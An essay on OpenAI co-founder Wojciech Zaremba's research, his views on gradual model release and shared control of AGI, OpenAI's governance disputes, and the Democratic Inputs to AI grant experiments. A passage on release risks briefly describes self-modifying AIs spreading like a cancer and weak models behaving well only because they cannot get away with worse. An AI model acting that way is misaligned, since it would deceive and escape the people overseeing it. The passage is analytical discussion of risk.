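# Wojciech Zaremba on AI alignment, OpenAI's safety strategy and democratic inputs to AI

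## Zaremba's career and research, 2013 to 2026

Wojciech Zaremba is a Polish computer scientist and one of the founders of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He led its robotics research, then the teams that built its first code-writing models, and later started groups that shape how its models behave and reason. In March 2026 he left model building to run the AI resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation, which funds protection against the risks of AI. His views on safety matter mainly because he helped build and release the technology and now helps direct a large budget for limiting its harm.

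A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text, which also lets it answer questions or translate. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for actions that lead to a goal. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or the public intend.

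OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a $1 billion commitment from Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others, according to Ward's *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI* (2023). It later spun off a for-profit subsidiary and took $10 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company, holds a large stake in it and makes grants. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Bret Taylor says a recapitalization in autumn 2025 opened the way to "significant resources", and restates a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The money Zaremba helps give away therefore depends a good deal on the commercial success of the company he co-founded.

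### From New York University to OpenAI

Zaremba studied in Warsaw and Paris and began his doctorate at New York University in September 2013, under Rob Fergus. He spent a year of it at Google Brain and another at Facebook AI Research, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Wojciech Zaremba*, and graduated in 2016. He was interested in machines that learn procedures, and the clearest example is a paper from his time at Google. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) fed short Python programs, one character at a time, to a recurrent network (a network with a memory of what it has read so far) and trained it to predict their output. One program starts from 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. The network had to produce those digits without being told what a plus sign means. Moving strictly from easy programs to hard ones sometimes worked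 worse than using hard ones throughout. Mixing some difficult examples into every stage worked better, and on a separate addition task it brought the network to 99% accuracy with nine-digit numbers. That test supplied the correct earlier digits before each new prediction, and Zaremba and Sutskever say that unaided answers would almost surely score lower. In these years he also co-wrote papers on regularizing recurrent networks, on spectral networks for graphs and on adversarial examples, and his thesis dealt directly with how machines learn algorithms.

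OpenAI's founders recruited Zaremba before he had finished his PhD. In *What could make AI conscious?* (2021), an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast, he recalls hearing the idea from Greg Brockman in New York and replying that they had to have Ilya Sutskever, his co-author. In November 2015 he met Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Andrej Karpathy in Napa, California, where they discussed what steps might lead to AGI and what was missing. Altman asked everyone why humanity has seen no aliens. The others had sophisticated answers, and Zaremba thought this was the group he wanted to work with. To join them, he turned down offers from large technology companies at salaries that Ward quotes as "borderline crazy".

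Such talk was unusual then. In Wisdom 2.0's *OpenAI Co-Founder, Wojciech Zaremba, Shares How OpenAI Was Built* (2025), he said AGI was "a dirty word" among researchers. In the same talk, he described a whiteboard where the founders had listed the components they would have to solve. Two of them were unsupervised learning, which became the pre-training of language models on raw text, and reinforcement learning that needs few examples. Both turned out to be central, but he admits he has forgotten the other entries, so the story is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds.

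### Robots that learned in simulation

Reinforcement learning was already producing strong players of board and video games, and Zaremba wanted to know whether it could teach a machine arbitrary physical tasks. He laid some of the groundwork with OpenAI Gym (2016), which he wrote with Brockman, Schulman and four others. Gym is a collection of simulated tasks with a common interface, through which a program submits an action and gets back an observation and a reward. This let researchers compare different algorithms on identical tasks. Later robotics papers, such as *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), also cited Gym.

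*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), with Zaremba as the last-named author, presented a way for robots to learn from failed attempts. A robot that learns by trial and error normally needs some attempts to succeed. If it is rewarded only for getting a puck onto a target, it may never earn a reward by moving at random, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers can write a reward for partial progress, but that takes work and knowledge of each task. Suppose a robot arm aims for goal g but pushes the puck to another spot, g′. The paper's algorithm keeps the record of the arm's actions, replaces g with g′, and recalculates the reward as if g′ had been the goal. The robot can then use the failed push to learn how to reach g′.

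*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) writes each recorded step as a state x_t, an action u_t and the next state x_{t+1}. The algorithm stores the step again with a goal that the same episode reached later. The network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns from goals reached by accident also helps it reach intended ones. This only works with "off-policy" learning algorithms, which can use experience from attempts at something else. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick and place objects using only success-or-failure rewards. Their comparisons showed that the relabelling made training possible, and the resulting policies (the networks that choose the actions) also completed the task on a physical robot.

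Policies trained in simulation often fail on real robots, because no simulator gets friction, weight, lighting and motor delays exactly right and the policy comes to depend on the simulator's errors. Domain randomization varies these properties at random across many simulations, so that the policy has to cope with all of them and the real world looks like one more variation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019), which Zaremba co-wrote, reports the effect on a vision network that estimates a cube's orientation. Without randomization, the network's error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

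In its 2018 Dactyl project, the team had already used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested positions, after months of manually tuning the ranges of variation. The result was fragile, and when Akkaya and colleagues reran the old policy on their updated equipment, its average fell from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0.

Automatic domain randomization replaced the manual tuning with a rule. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. Every property, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, has a lower and an upper bound, and each new simulation uses a value drawn uniformly from that range. At intervals the algorithm sets one property to one of its bounds, leaves the rest random and records how well the policy does. If the average result is above a high threshold, the bound moves outward, and if it is below a low threshold,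 the bound moves back in, so the ranges widen only as the policy learns to handle them. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the Earth's is 9.8).

The team measured the spread of the simulated worlds as the average of log(upper bound − lower bound) over all properties, and a wider spread went with better performance on the real robot. On the block task, with equal training time, the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row out of a possible 50, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A much longer training run with automatic ranges raised the average to 32.0.

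Existing software worked out the moves for the Rubik's Cube, so the robot hand's task was sensing and control. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and performed the same scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is as hard as undoing it. The team ran ten trials per policy.

| How the ranges were set | What read the cube's faces | Mean steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
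| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, about two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatically, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

It is fair to say that the hand solved a Rubik's Cube, but it usually failed, succeeding in only two of ten trials (20 per cent). The best results also relied on a modified cube with electronics inside that reported how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply that information, the hand never finished solving the cube.

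The paper also found that the policy network, which had a memory, adapted to the cube it was handling. In simulation, a flip took about 4 seconds once the network had settled, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the times jumped and then fell again. Zaremba explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021) that the network detects that a face was hard to turn and presses harder next time. Nobody programmed this behavior. The network learned it by practicing in so many different simulated worlds that no single fixed routine would work in all of them.

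### Why he closed the robotics team

Zaremba revealed on Gradient Dissent that he had disbanded the robotics team, mainly because of a lack of data. The group had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data from its own simulations. He had since come to believe that pre-training gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had nothing like the internet's text to pre-train on. Video models might eventually fill the gap, but they needed orders of magnitude more computation than text models, and one big enough might run too slowly to control a robot. He also preferred fields with one or two open problems to a field with several at once.

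Hardware also caused problems. Zaremba said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one colleague's model consistently performed better with the cube than everyone else's, for no visible reason. The colleague turned out to be running it from a faster laptop, which shortened the delay between sensing and moving.

Zaremba called the decision hard and said that he still believed in the approach, and that a company whose mission was robotics should probably have continued. If he were starting such a company, he said, he would spend about $10 million recording people as they steered robots, and train on the recordings. The hand's results fit his diagnosis, since 13,000 simulated years of training had produced only an unreliable skill with one object. The results cannot show whether he was right to bet, for OpenAI, that text was the quicker route to AGI.

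### Codex and Copilot

Code had the training data that robotics lacked. By 2021 Zaremba was managing OpenAI's language and code teams, and he described their work on the Lex Fridman Podcast. GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, had picked up rudimentary programming from internet text, enough to write a function that adds two numbers. His teams then trained models on both language and code and offered them to outside developers as Codex. The first product built on Codex was Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub. A programmer writes a comment in their editor saying what should happen next, and Copilot proposes perhaps ten lines of code that do it, using the variables and libraries already in the file. Zaremba saw this as the latest step in a long progression from punch cards to languages like Python, with each step letting more people program. He wanted biologists who work on DNA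 to be able to program without long study.

He also noted that a computer can run and test a program, while a person has to judge whether a paragraph makes sense, so a model could write code, check it and improve with little human help. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on Codex by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, with Zaremba again the last-named author, tested the model this way on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Models have since surpassed those scores, and as of late 2026 AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer.

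### From model behaviour to the Foundation

Ward reports that by early 2023 Zaremba was leading the team responsible for human feedback, which uses reinforcement learning to guide a model's behaviour according to people's judgments of its answers. That year he was also the first-named author of OpenAI's grant program on democratic inputs to AI. He had told Gradient Dissent two years earlier that human feedback began as safety research, as a way to get human values into a model, and then also made the models more capable. He suggested that safety and capability may be the same thing, since customers want a model that people can control.

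That holds only while the customer's wishes agree with everyone else's interests, and Zaremba's later work ran into cases where they conflict. According to Heath's *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026), he started the team that guides the personality of OpenAI's models and the work that became its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In his Wisdom 2.0 talk, he found Sutskever's proposal for an AI that loves humanity compelling but awkward in practice, since it is unclear whether such a model should refuse to revise emails for a cigarette company. He doubted that its makers were entitled to decide what is good for people, and cited Prohibition as a failed attempt to do so. He thought the closest thing to an answer was that AI should empower its user within limits, some of them set by law, and that it must refuse, for example, to help manufacture a pandemic.

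In March 2026 Taylor announced that Zaremba was joining the OpenAI Foundation as Head of AI Resilience, in charge of one of the three initial priority programs the Foundation lists. Zaremba had spent more than a decade at OpenAI, and the new post moved him from frontier research to grantmaking.

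## Gradual release, shared power and OpenAI's governance disputes

Zaremba discussed when a laboratory should let other people use a strong model, and who should be in charge of that decision, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2021. He was speaking off the cuff and hedged a good deal, but he made substantive arguments. The disputes at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 made some of them harder to defend.

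### Releasing models in small steps

Zaremba said OpenAI's researchers could see some of a new model's abilities, but "we don't even fully understand everything that the model can do". GPT-3's ability to do simple programming is a good example. He thought letting outsiders probe the model was one of the best ways to learn more.

He shared the common worries about AGI and favoured iterative deployment, in which a company releases a slightly better version, lets people try it and criticize it, finds the fundamental problems, and then releases the next one. He said he had seen this work many times. He did not want a laboratory to keep a powerful system to itself while the public knew only much weaker ones. He called that gap an overhang and feared that a release after a huge one could have a "random chaotic impact on the world".

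Fridman brought up Tesla's driver-assistance software as a comparison. Tesla installs a neural network in its cars, drivers encounter cases it handles badly, people label those cases with the right response, and the company retrains the network and releases a new version. Zaremba believed this was "the way to go". He expected repeating this process to lead eventually to a system that makes no mistakes, because each mistake provides the data needed to correct it. He also wanted to start where errors would do little harm. For instance, he hoped for AI therapists but wanted them to work alongside humans at first and stay out of high-stakes cases.

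Cars suit this argument unusually well because crashes are easy to notice, each one harms a limited number of people, and roads change little from year to year. But a language model that subtly misleads its users may never fail visibly, and a more capable successor can fail in ways that earlier fixes don't cover.

The argument for gradual release also gets weaker as the stakes rise. On Gradient Dissent, the same year, Zaremba described three stages of AI development. AI first becomes enormously valuable, and the main risk is that people lose their jobs. It then threatens national security, for example by swaying elections, and finally it threatens humanity's existence. He would not put a probability on the last stage, and he advised worrying mostly about the early ones while keeping all of them in mind. Gradual release can expose job losses or election manipulation while there is still time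 to respond, but if a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to retrain the model. A defender can reply that dangerous behaviour would appear first in milder forms, in weaker models. That is plausible, and probably the best reason for small steps, but it assumes that danger grows smoothly with capability and that a weak model's good behaviour is not just a result of being unable to get away with anything worse.

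Release also speeds up competition. Each public model shows rivals what is possible and gives investors a reason to fund the next attempt. Zaremba had explained on Gradient Dissent why a crowded field might be dangerous. In the gloomier of two futures he described, AI is so valuable that several organisations build superhuman systems. People keep changing the code of these systems, and the systems change their own. He pointed out that DNA is also code, and that small errors in it can produce a cancer that works against its host. People may know what each AI is optimizing for and whom it serves if there are only a couple, but when there are many and their code constantly changes, natural selection favours whichever version is best at spreading.

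The host, Lukas Biewald, objected that AIs might settle into a stable arrangement in which none can take the others' resources. Zaremba agreed this was possible. But he thought one harmful AI could arise by chance among thousands of benign ones, and that the benign ones might not have been trained to defend anything.

Someone who shares his view could answer that secrecy would not prevent such a race, because the money in AI will attract competitors anyway, and that a public with some experience of AI is better able to regulate it. I think this answer works as an argument against a laboratory finishing a powerful system and then hiding it.

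It is not an argument against building more slowly, which would also keep the overhang small. A policy of releasing "slightly better versions" also does not specify how long a company should wait between releases, or what discovery should make it stop. A company could release a model every month or every three years and call either schedule iterative deployment.

Zaremba also valued release because it wins people over. He said that trust is like glass, easy to crack, and that the best way to convince people is often to let them experience a technology. Some programmers were afraid of Copilot, then tried it and loved it. Their reaction is good evidence that Copilot was useful, but users are poorly placed to spot harms that build up slowly or affect other people.

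### Love as a weighted sum of rewards

Fridman recalled programming a model car so carelessly that it drove into a wall at full speed, and imagining the same bug in software that controls nuclear weapons. Zaremba agreed that the work calls for seriousness, but said such thoughts evoke fear, which he called "quite debilitating". He preferred to "build things out of love rather than fear", though he granted that the fear exists.

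Zaremba defined love in terms of reward functions, which in reinforcement learning are the rules that score what an agent does. He thought of people as having reward functions too, for food, warmth, human connection and so on, which differ from person to person. In his view, to love someone is to help them optimize their own reward function, meaning the things they care about, even where you would have chosen differently for them. Fridman suggested that this amounts to combining two reward functions, and Zaremba agreed, "maybe like with a weight" that depends on the relationship.

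Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding what to do on Saturday. Write R_A for Ana's reward, R_B for Ben's, and w for the weight, between 0 and 1, that Ana gives to Ben's wishes. Ana then picks the plan with the highest value of (1 − w) × R_A + w × R_B. With some invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Plan | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Combined score at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hike | 10 | 0 | 5 |
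| Film | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Concert | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If w is 0, Ana insists on the hike. At equal weights, and for any w between about 0.36 and 0.67, she picks the film, which is nobody's favourite. At w = 1 she ignores her own wishes and picks the concert. Zaremba said that optimizing another person's reward function without your own may create codependency. The example gives one reason to avoid doing so, since if Ben is just as selfless, he insists on the hike and the two still disagree, with their positions swapped. Zaremba said he was not sure what the right weight is.

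Choosing the weight is hard because rewards have no common unit. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, with the concert still first and the hike last, but at equal weights Ana now picks the concert, which scores 50 against 38 for the film. "Equal weight" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The two men also talked about extending the sum to all 7 billion or so people. At that scale, choosing the weights is a political question because they determine how much each person's interests count.

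Zaremba saw that even one person may not have a single reward function. Someone may want to eat a doughnut but also want to gain muscle, and may eat it anyway, "kind of against yourself". An AI that learns from what people do will conclude that this person wants doughnuts, but one that learns from what they say will keep doughnuts away from them. His answer for people was a self-love in which their different sides accept each other, but this gives engineers little guidance.

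It is also unclear whose interests belong in the sum. When Fridman asked whether an AI that seems to suffer deserves empathy, Zaremba thought it does. In a Twitter (now X) post that Fridman read out, Zaremba had borrowed Stephen Hawking's question about what breathes fire into equations and asked what makes a given computation conscious. He tentatively guessed that consciousness has to do with compression, meaning that a mind builds a simplified model of reality to predict it, and that self-consciousness might come from a compressor trying to compress itself. He hoped that science would eventually explain consciousness well enough for people to assign it a value; until it does, any weight given to an AI's interests is a guess.

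All this is more useful as a description of what a good AI would aim at than as a way to build one. Zaremba wanted an AI friend to help him with his own goals, not to maximize the time he spent with it, which constrains any company that earns money from attention. He also sketched how to train such a friend. People would read transcripts of its conversations, point out where there was a "more loving way to go about it", and train the model in that direction. This method has the usual weakness of human feedback. Reviewers see the conversation but not its effect on the person's life, so a model that has only learned to sound loving can be rated as highly as one that helps. And if Ana and Ben both want something that hurts a third person, the sum of their reward functions doesn't count the harm to that person.

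### Who should control AGI

Fridman asked whether possessing something like AGI might corrupt Zaremba. Zaremba replied that "at some point" one should work toward distributing the power, so that a large group of people controls AGI rather than a small one. On Gradient Dissent, he had said that OpenAI could share three things: money, for example as a universal basic income; the technology itself; or governance, so that "humanity as a whole can decide on what to do with this technology".

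He had much less to say about how to do it, and deferred to Sam Altman. Altman had written a blog post proposing to tax the equity of companies, instead of their profits, and to distribute the proceeds. Zaremba said he had "insane trust" in him, partly because Altman had already spent a lot of money on a basic-income project, and added that he loved him as a friend. He described himself as something of a "naive hippie" who struggled to understand how politics works. (It was Fridman who called voting every four years an outdated idea. The automatic transcript does not mark who is speaking, so the remark is easy to misattribute.)

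Altman's tax would distribute money without changing who makes decisions about AI. Zaremba was candid about the limits of his own knowledge, and it is reasonable to rely on a colleague who knows more about a subject. The character of whoever first holds power also matters, because only someone who holds power can give it away. Friendship and generosity are evidence of good character, but the purpose of distributing power is to keep people from having to depend on one person's character.

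In remarks on markets, Zaremba observed that everyone values clean air, yet companies can pollute it for free because nobody has put a price on it. He saw aligning such incentives as the purpose of politics. An AI laboratory is in a similar position when it profits from a release and other people bear much of the risk. By that reasoning, even a well-meaning laboratory needs someone outside it who can penalize it or block a release. OpenAI's 2023 grant program on democratic inputs was one attempt to give the public a part in governance. Within OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had authority over Altman.

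### The extinction statement and the board crisis

Zaremba took a public position on the risk of extinction from AI before the board crisis began. On 30 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), prominent researchers and the heads of leading laboratories endorsed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Zaremba, Altman, Sutskever, Schulman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Two years earlier, Zaremba had warned against focusing only on the last of his three stages but had also said to bear it in mind, so signing fits his earlier view. The statement did not commit its signatories to slower releases or any other measure.

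On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director, and that Murati would be interim chief executive. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2023), that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public, and that the disagreement came to a head around the company's first developer conference that month. If they were right, OpenAI's leaders had split over how fast to take the steps in iterative deployment, which the strategy itself leaves open. Fortune (2024) later reported that Murati had warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety", although she eventually supported Altman's return.

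The crisis divided two people close to Zaremba, Sutskever and Altman. Zaremba had told Fridman that Sutskever was a very close friend, and Sutskever sat on the board that dismissed Altman. By Monday Sutskever regretted his part in the dismissal, and he signed a letter in which staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. By the end of that day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. With 97% of the staff on the list, Zaremba very probably signed too, but the count doesn't confirm that he did or show his reasons.

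The board reinstated Altman five days after removing him. Although nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave if he did not come back, Altman wrote in a message to staff, published by OpenAI, that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He included Zaremba ("Wojciech") in that team.

The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not enforce its decision, because the staff would follow him and not the board. The reversal can be seen as power spreading outwards, since hundreds of employees prevailed over a few directors, but their jobs depended on the company, and they were no closer to being "humanity as a whole" than the board was. Whatever they thought of the board's decision, anyone who relied on Altman to arrange the sharing of power, as Zaremba had in 2021, should have been uncomfortable that trust in him had proved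 stronger than the board that was supposed to check him.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit and the departures

In early 2024 Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that Musk alleged OpenAI had strayed from its mission of building responsible AI and become beholden to Microsoft. Zaremba was not among the defendants they listed, but he signed the company's reply of 5 March, OpenAI (2024), with Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman and Altman.

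The five founders wrote that in early 2017 they realized AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than a nonprofit could raise. Musk had urged them to announce a $1 billion commitment at the start and had offered to cover any shortfall. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. When the founders discussed a for-profit company in late 2017, Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. They wrote that they refused because "it was against the mission for any individual to have absolute control over OpenAI". Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left soon afterwards.

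This account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but some of it is based on Musk's own emails. In December 2018 he told the founders that they needed billions of dollars a year and that even several hundred million would not be enough, so it is hard to argue that he expected OpenAI to remain a small charity.

The refusal to let one person control OpenAI matches what Zaremba told Fridman about AGI, but it is only a first step. The view of sharing in the 2024 reply was also narrower than Zaremba's in 2021, when he said on Gradient Dissent that OpenAI was sharing its technology "maximally". In the reply, the founders quoted an early email in which Sutskever told Musk that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk had answered "Yup". The founders pointed instead to the free version of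 their product, which they said hundreds of millions of people used. A free product gives people access to a model, but the company can change or withdraw it without asking them.

By September 2024, Sutskever had left, Schulman had moved to the rival laboratory Anthropic and Brockman was on sabbatical. Fortune (2024) counted only Altman and Zaremba, out of 11 original co-founders, as still working at the company full-time. Zaremba's staying suggests that he remained confident in OpenAI, or at least thought he could do more good inside it, but it does not show what he thought of each decision.

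Fortune reported that nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 experts who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in a proposed restructuring. They warned that the plan would let the company buy its way out of the nonprofit's control and remove key safeguards. Appealing to public officials with the power to block the company was closer to the distributed control Zaremba had called for than his own reliance on Altman was.

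In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then Zaremba had moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose authority over the company had been disputed in the board crisis and the restructuring.

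## Democratic Inputs to AI: how it worked and what came of it

In early May 2023, Zaremba and six OpenAI colleagues met Colin Megill at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Megill is one of the creators of Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. Perrigo reports in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that Zaremba wanted Megill's help. Zaremba had said in 2021 that control of AGI should not stay with a few people, but had said little about how to share it. Polis showed how thousands of strangers might agree on a rule.

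People on Polis write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's statements. The software groups people who voted alike, without needing to know their age or party, and then looks for statements that have support in every group. Suppose a town is arguing about a new road. One group agrees that traffic is ruining the high street and rejects a statement about protecting the meadow, while another group votes the opposite way. If both groups agree that lorries should not pass the school, Polis highlights that statement, even if another one has more votes in total. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, note that this principle is often called bridging and that Twitter's Community Notes also uses it.

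### The grant program

On 25 May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Zaremba is the first of seven authors on the announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The others are Arka Dhar, Lama Ahmad, Tyna Eloundou, Shibani Santurkar, Sandhini Agarwal and Jade Leung. His place as first author and his meeting with Megill suggest that he was a driving force at this stage, but they don't show which ideas were his.

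Each winning team had to build a prototype, try it with at least 500 people, release its code under an open-source licence and publish a report by 20 October, about three months after the winners were due to hear. Teams could pick from a list of questions or write their own. The sample questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, whether and when it should give medical, financial or legal advice, and whom an image generator should show when asked for "a CEO". Zaremba and his co-authors wanted questions that could not be answered yes or no, and they cared more about better methods than about the answers.

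They defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides on an outcome by a transparent method. They used "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people come to understand each other's views and reconsider their own. An ordinary opinion poll may survey a representative group, but it doesn't include deliberation or a transparent method for deciding on an outcome.

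The announcement called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them, but the grants covered only how a model behaves, partly because OpenAI could test a proposed rule by comparing two versions of a model. They did not cover whether to release a model at all, the question at the centre of Zaremba's argument for iterative deployment. A parallel pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project came a little closer to that question. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, it ranked the AI risks that most worried the US public, and the ranking was supposed to inform release criteria. The results of the grant experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

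Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. OpenAI published the results in January 2024 in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Few people worked in this field. OpenAI thanked Megill, Aviv Ovadya and Ariel Procaccia in its 2023 announcement, and Ovadya and Procaccia went on to work on winning projects.

### Collective Dialogues and the least supportive group

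One of those projects borrowed from peace negotiations, where mediators look for common ground before they tackle harder issues. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans read background material, answered open questions and voted on other people's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so a statistical model estimated how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't seen.

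The team picked the answers with the broadest support across groups. GPT-4 turned those answers into 30 to 40 possible clauses, and the organisers kept 7 to 15. Experts corrected the draft, a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on it, and a final group of 1,000 voted. The process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000 per topic.

"Broadest support" can mean several things, and the choice can change the winner. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the participants and group B the other 30%, and they are considering two policies:

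| | Support in A | Support in B | Total support | Lowest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 72% | 70.6% | 70% |

Counting total support would select policy 1, which most of group B rejects. Konya and colleagues instead scored each proposal i by its lowest support in any group, b_i = min(a_i1, a_i2, …, a_iN), where a_ij is the share of group j that agrees with it. Policy 1 scores 20 and policy 2 scores 70, so policy 2 wins. In the real project, the team used this rule to rank participants' answers before drafting began, and only measured support for the finished policies.

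The rule is crude because it ignores group size and lets the least agreeable group block any proposal. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a more flexible formula, a weighted average of support in which group j gets the weight e^(α(b_i − a_ij)) × s_j^β, where s_j is the group's share of the population. A higher α shifts influence towards the least supportive group, and a higher β shifts it towards the largest. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives total support, while a very large α with β at 0 gives the minimum. If α is 0 and β is ½, each group is weighted by the square root of its size. Policy 1 then gets 65.3% and policy 2 gets 70.8%, so even this mild correction in favour of the smaller group reverses the result.

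The finished policies were popular, with overall support of 75% for the medical rules, 78% for the vaccine rules and 81% for the rules on conflicts. Each policy had the support of at least 72% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 72% of Republicans. For the vaccine rules, support was 87% among Democrats and 72% among Republicans. Some demographic groups may have had only about 100 members, though, so a figure of 70% for one of them would have a margin of error of roughly nine points. The participants were also more excited about AI than the US public.

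Support was highest for clauses that left little to dispute. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported always suggesting a medical professional, but only 64% supported the clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus, which is where an assistant most needs guidance. One of the most popular clauses was simply that the rules should be updated regularly. Konya and colleagues admit that their process does not directly handle cases where a decision must be made without consensus.

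The choice of groups matters too. Every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. The bridging score might not have protected them either, because the team grouped people by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and a minority spread thinly across those groups hardly lowers support in any of them. Grouping people by their votes, as Polis does, is more likely to find such a minority.

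### Five statements for a hundred people

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) sought a short list of statements that together represent the whole population proportionally, rather than one position that everyone could accept. They asked 100 Americans to describe in their own words how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and used a language model to condense the answers into five statements.

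With 100 people and five statements, every 20 people are entitled to one statement. Fish and colleagues assign 20 people to each statement, then look for legitimate complaints. A group of at least 20 people has one if they would all rate the same other statement, even one nobody has written yet, at or above a certain level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level. A list that allows no such complaint satisfies what the paper calls balanced justified representation.

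The equal assignment fixes a weakness in an older test. Suppose three statements are chosen for three people, two who care about privacy and one who cares about truthfulness. A list with one statement on privacy and two on truthfulness passes the older test because everyone can find something they like, but it gives one person two thirds of the list. The new rule assigns exactly one person to each statement, so one of the two privacy supporters is assigned a statement on truthfulness and has a legitimate complaint.

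The language model predicts how much a person would agree with a statement they have never seen, and it writes new statements to suit a particular set of people. Fish and colleagues proved that their method always produces a fair list if the model does both perfectly. Since no model does, they also tested its predictions and its drafting separately.

In a second survey of 100 different Americans, 75% said that one of the five statements captured their view "perfectly" and 18% said "mostly". The main concerns were privacy and data security, user control and truthfulness. The statements summarized opinion well, but a company still has to choose what its chatbot does when two of them conflict. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) continued the research in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, which presents a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

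### Value cards

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, thought voting on statements collected the wrong kind of information. Klingefjord and colleagues point to a project that used Polis to find shared principles for an AI model and ended up with "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people can vote for the same statement and mean different things by it, and neither of these statements helps a model much with a hard question.

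They define a value as a criterion that people use when making choices and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want it to be open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy is a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

A chatbot interviewed participants about specific questions, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. It turned their answers into "values cards", short descriptions of what to pay attention to in each situation. A supporter of abortion rights might want the reply to encourage the girl to make her own choice, and an opponent might want it to help her find people with more life experience. These aims sound much less opposed than "pro-choice" and "pro-life", and one reply could do both.

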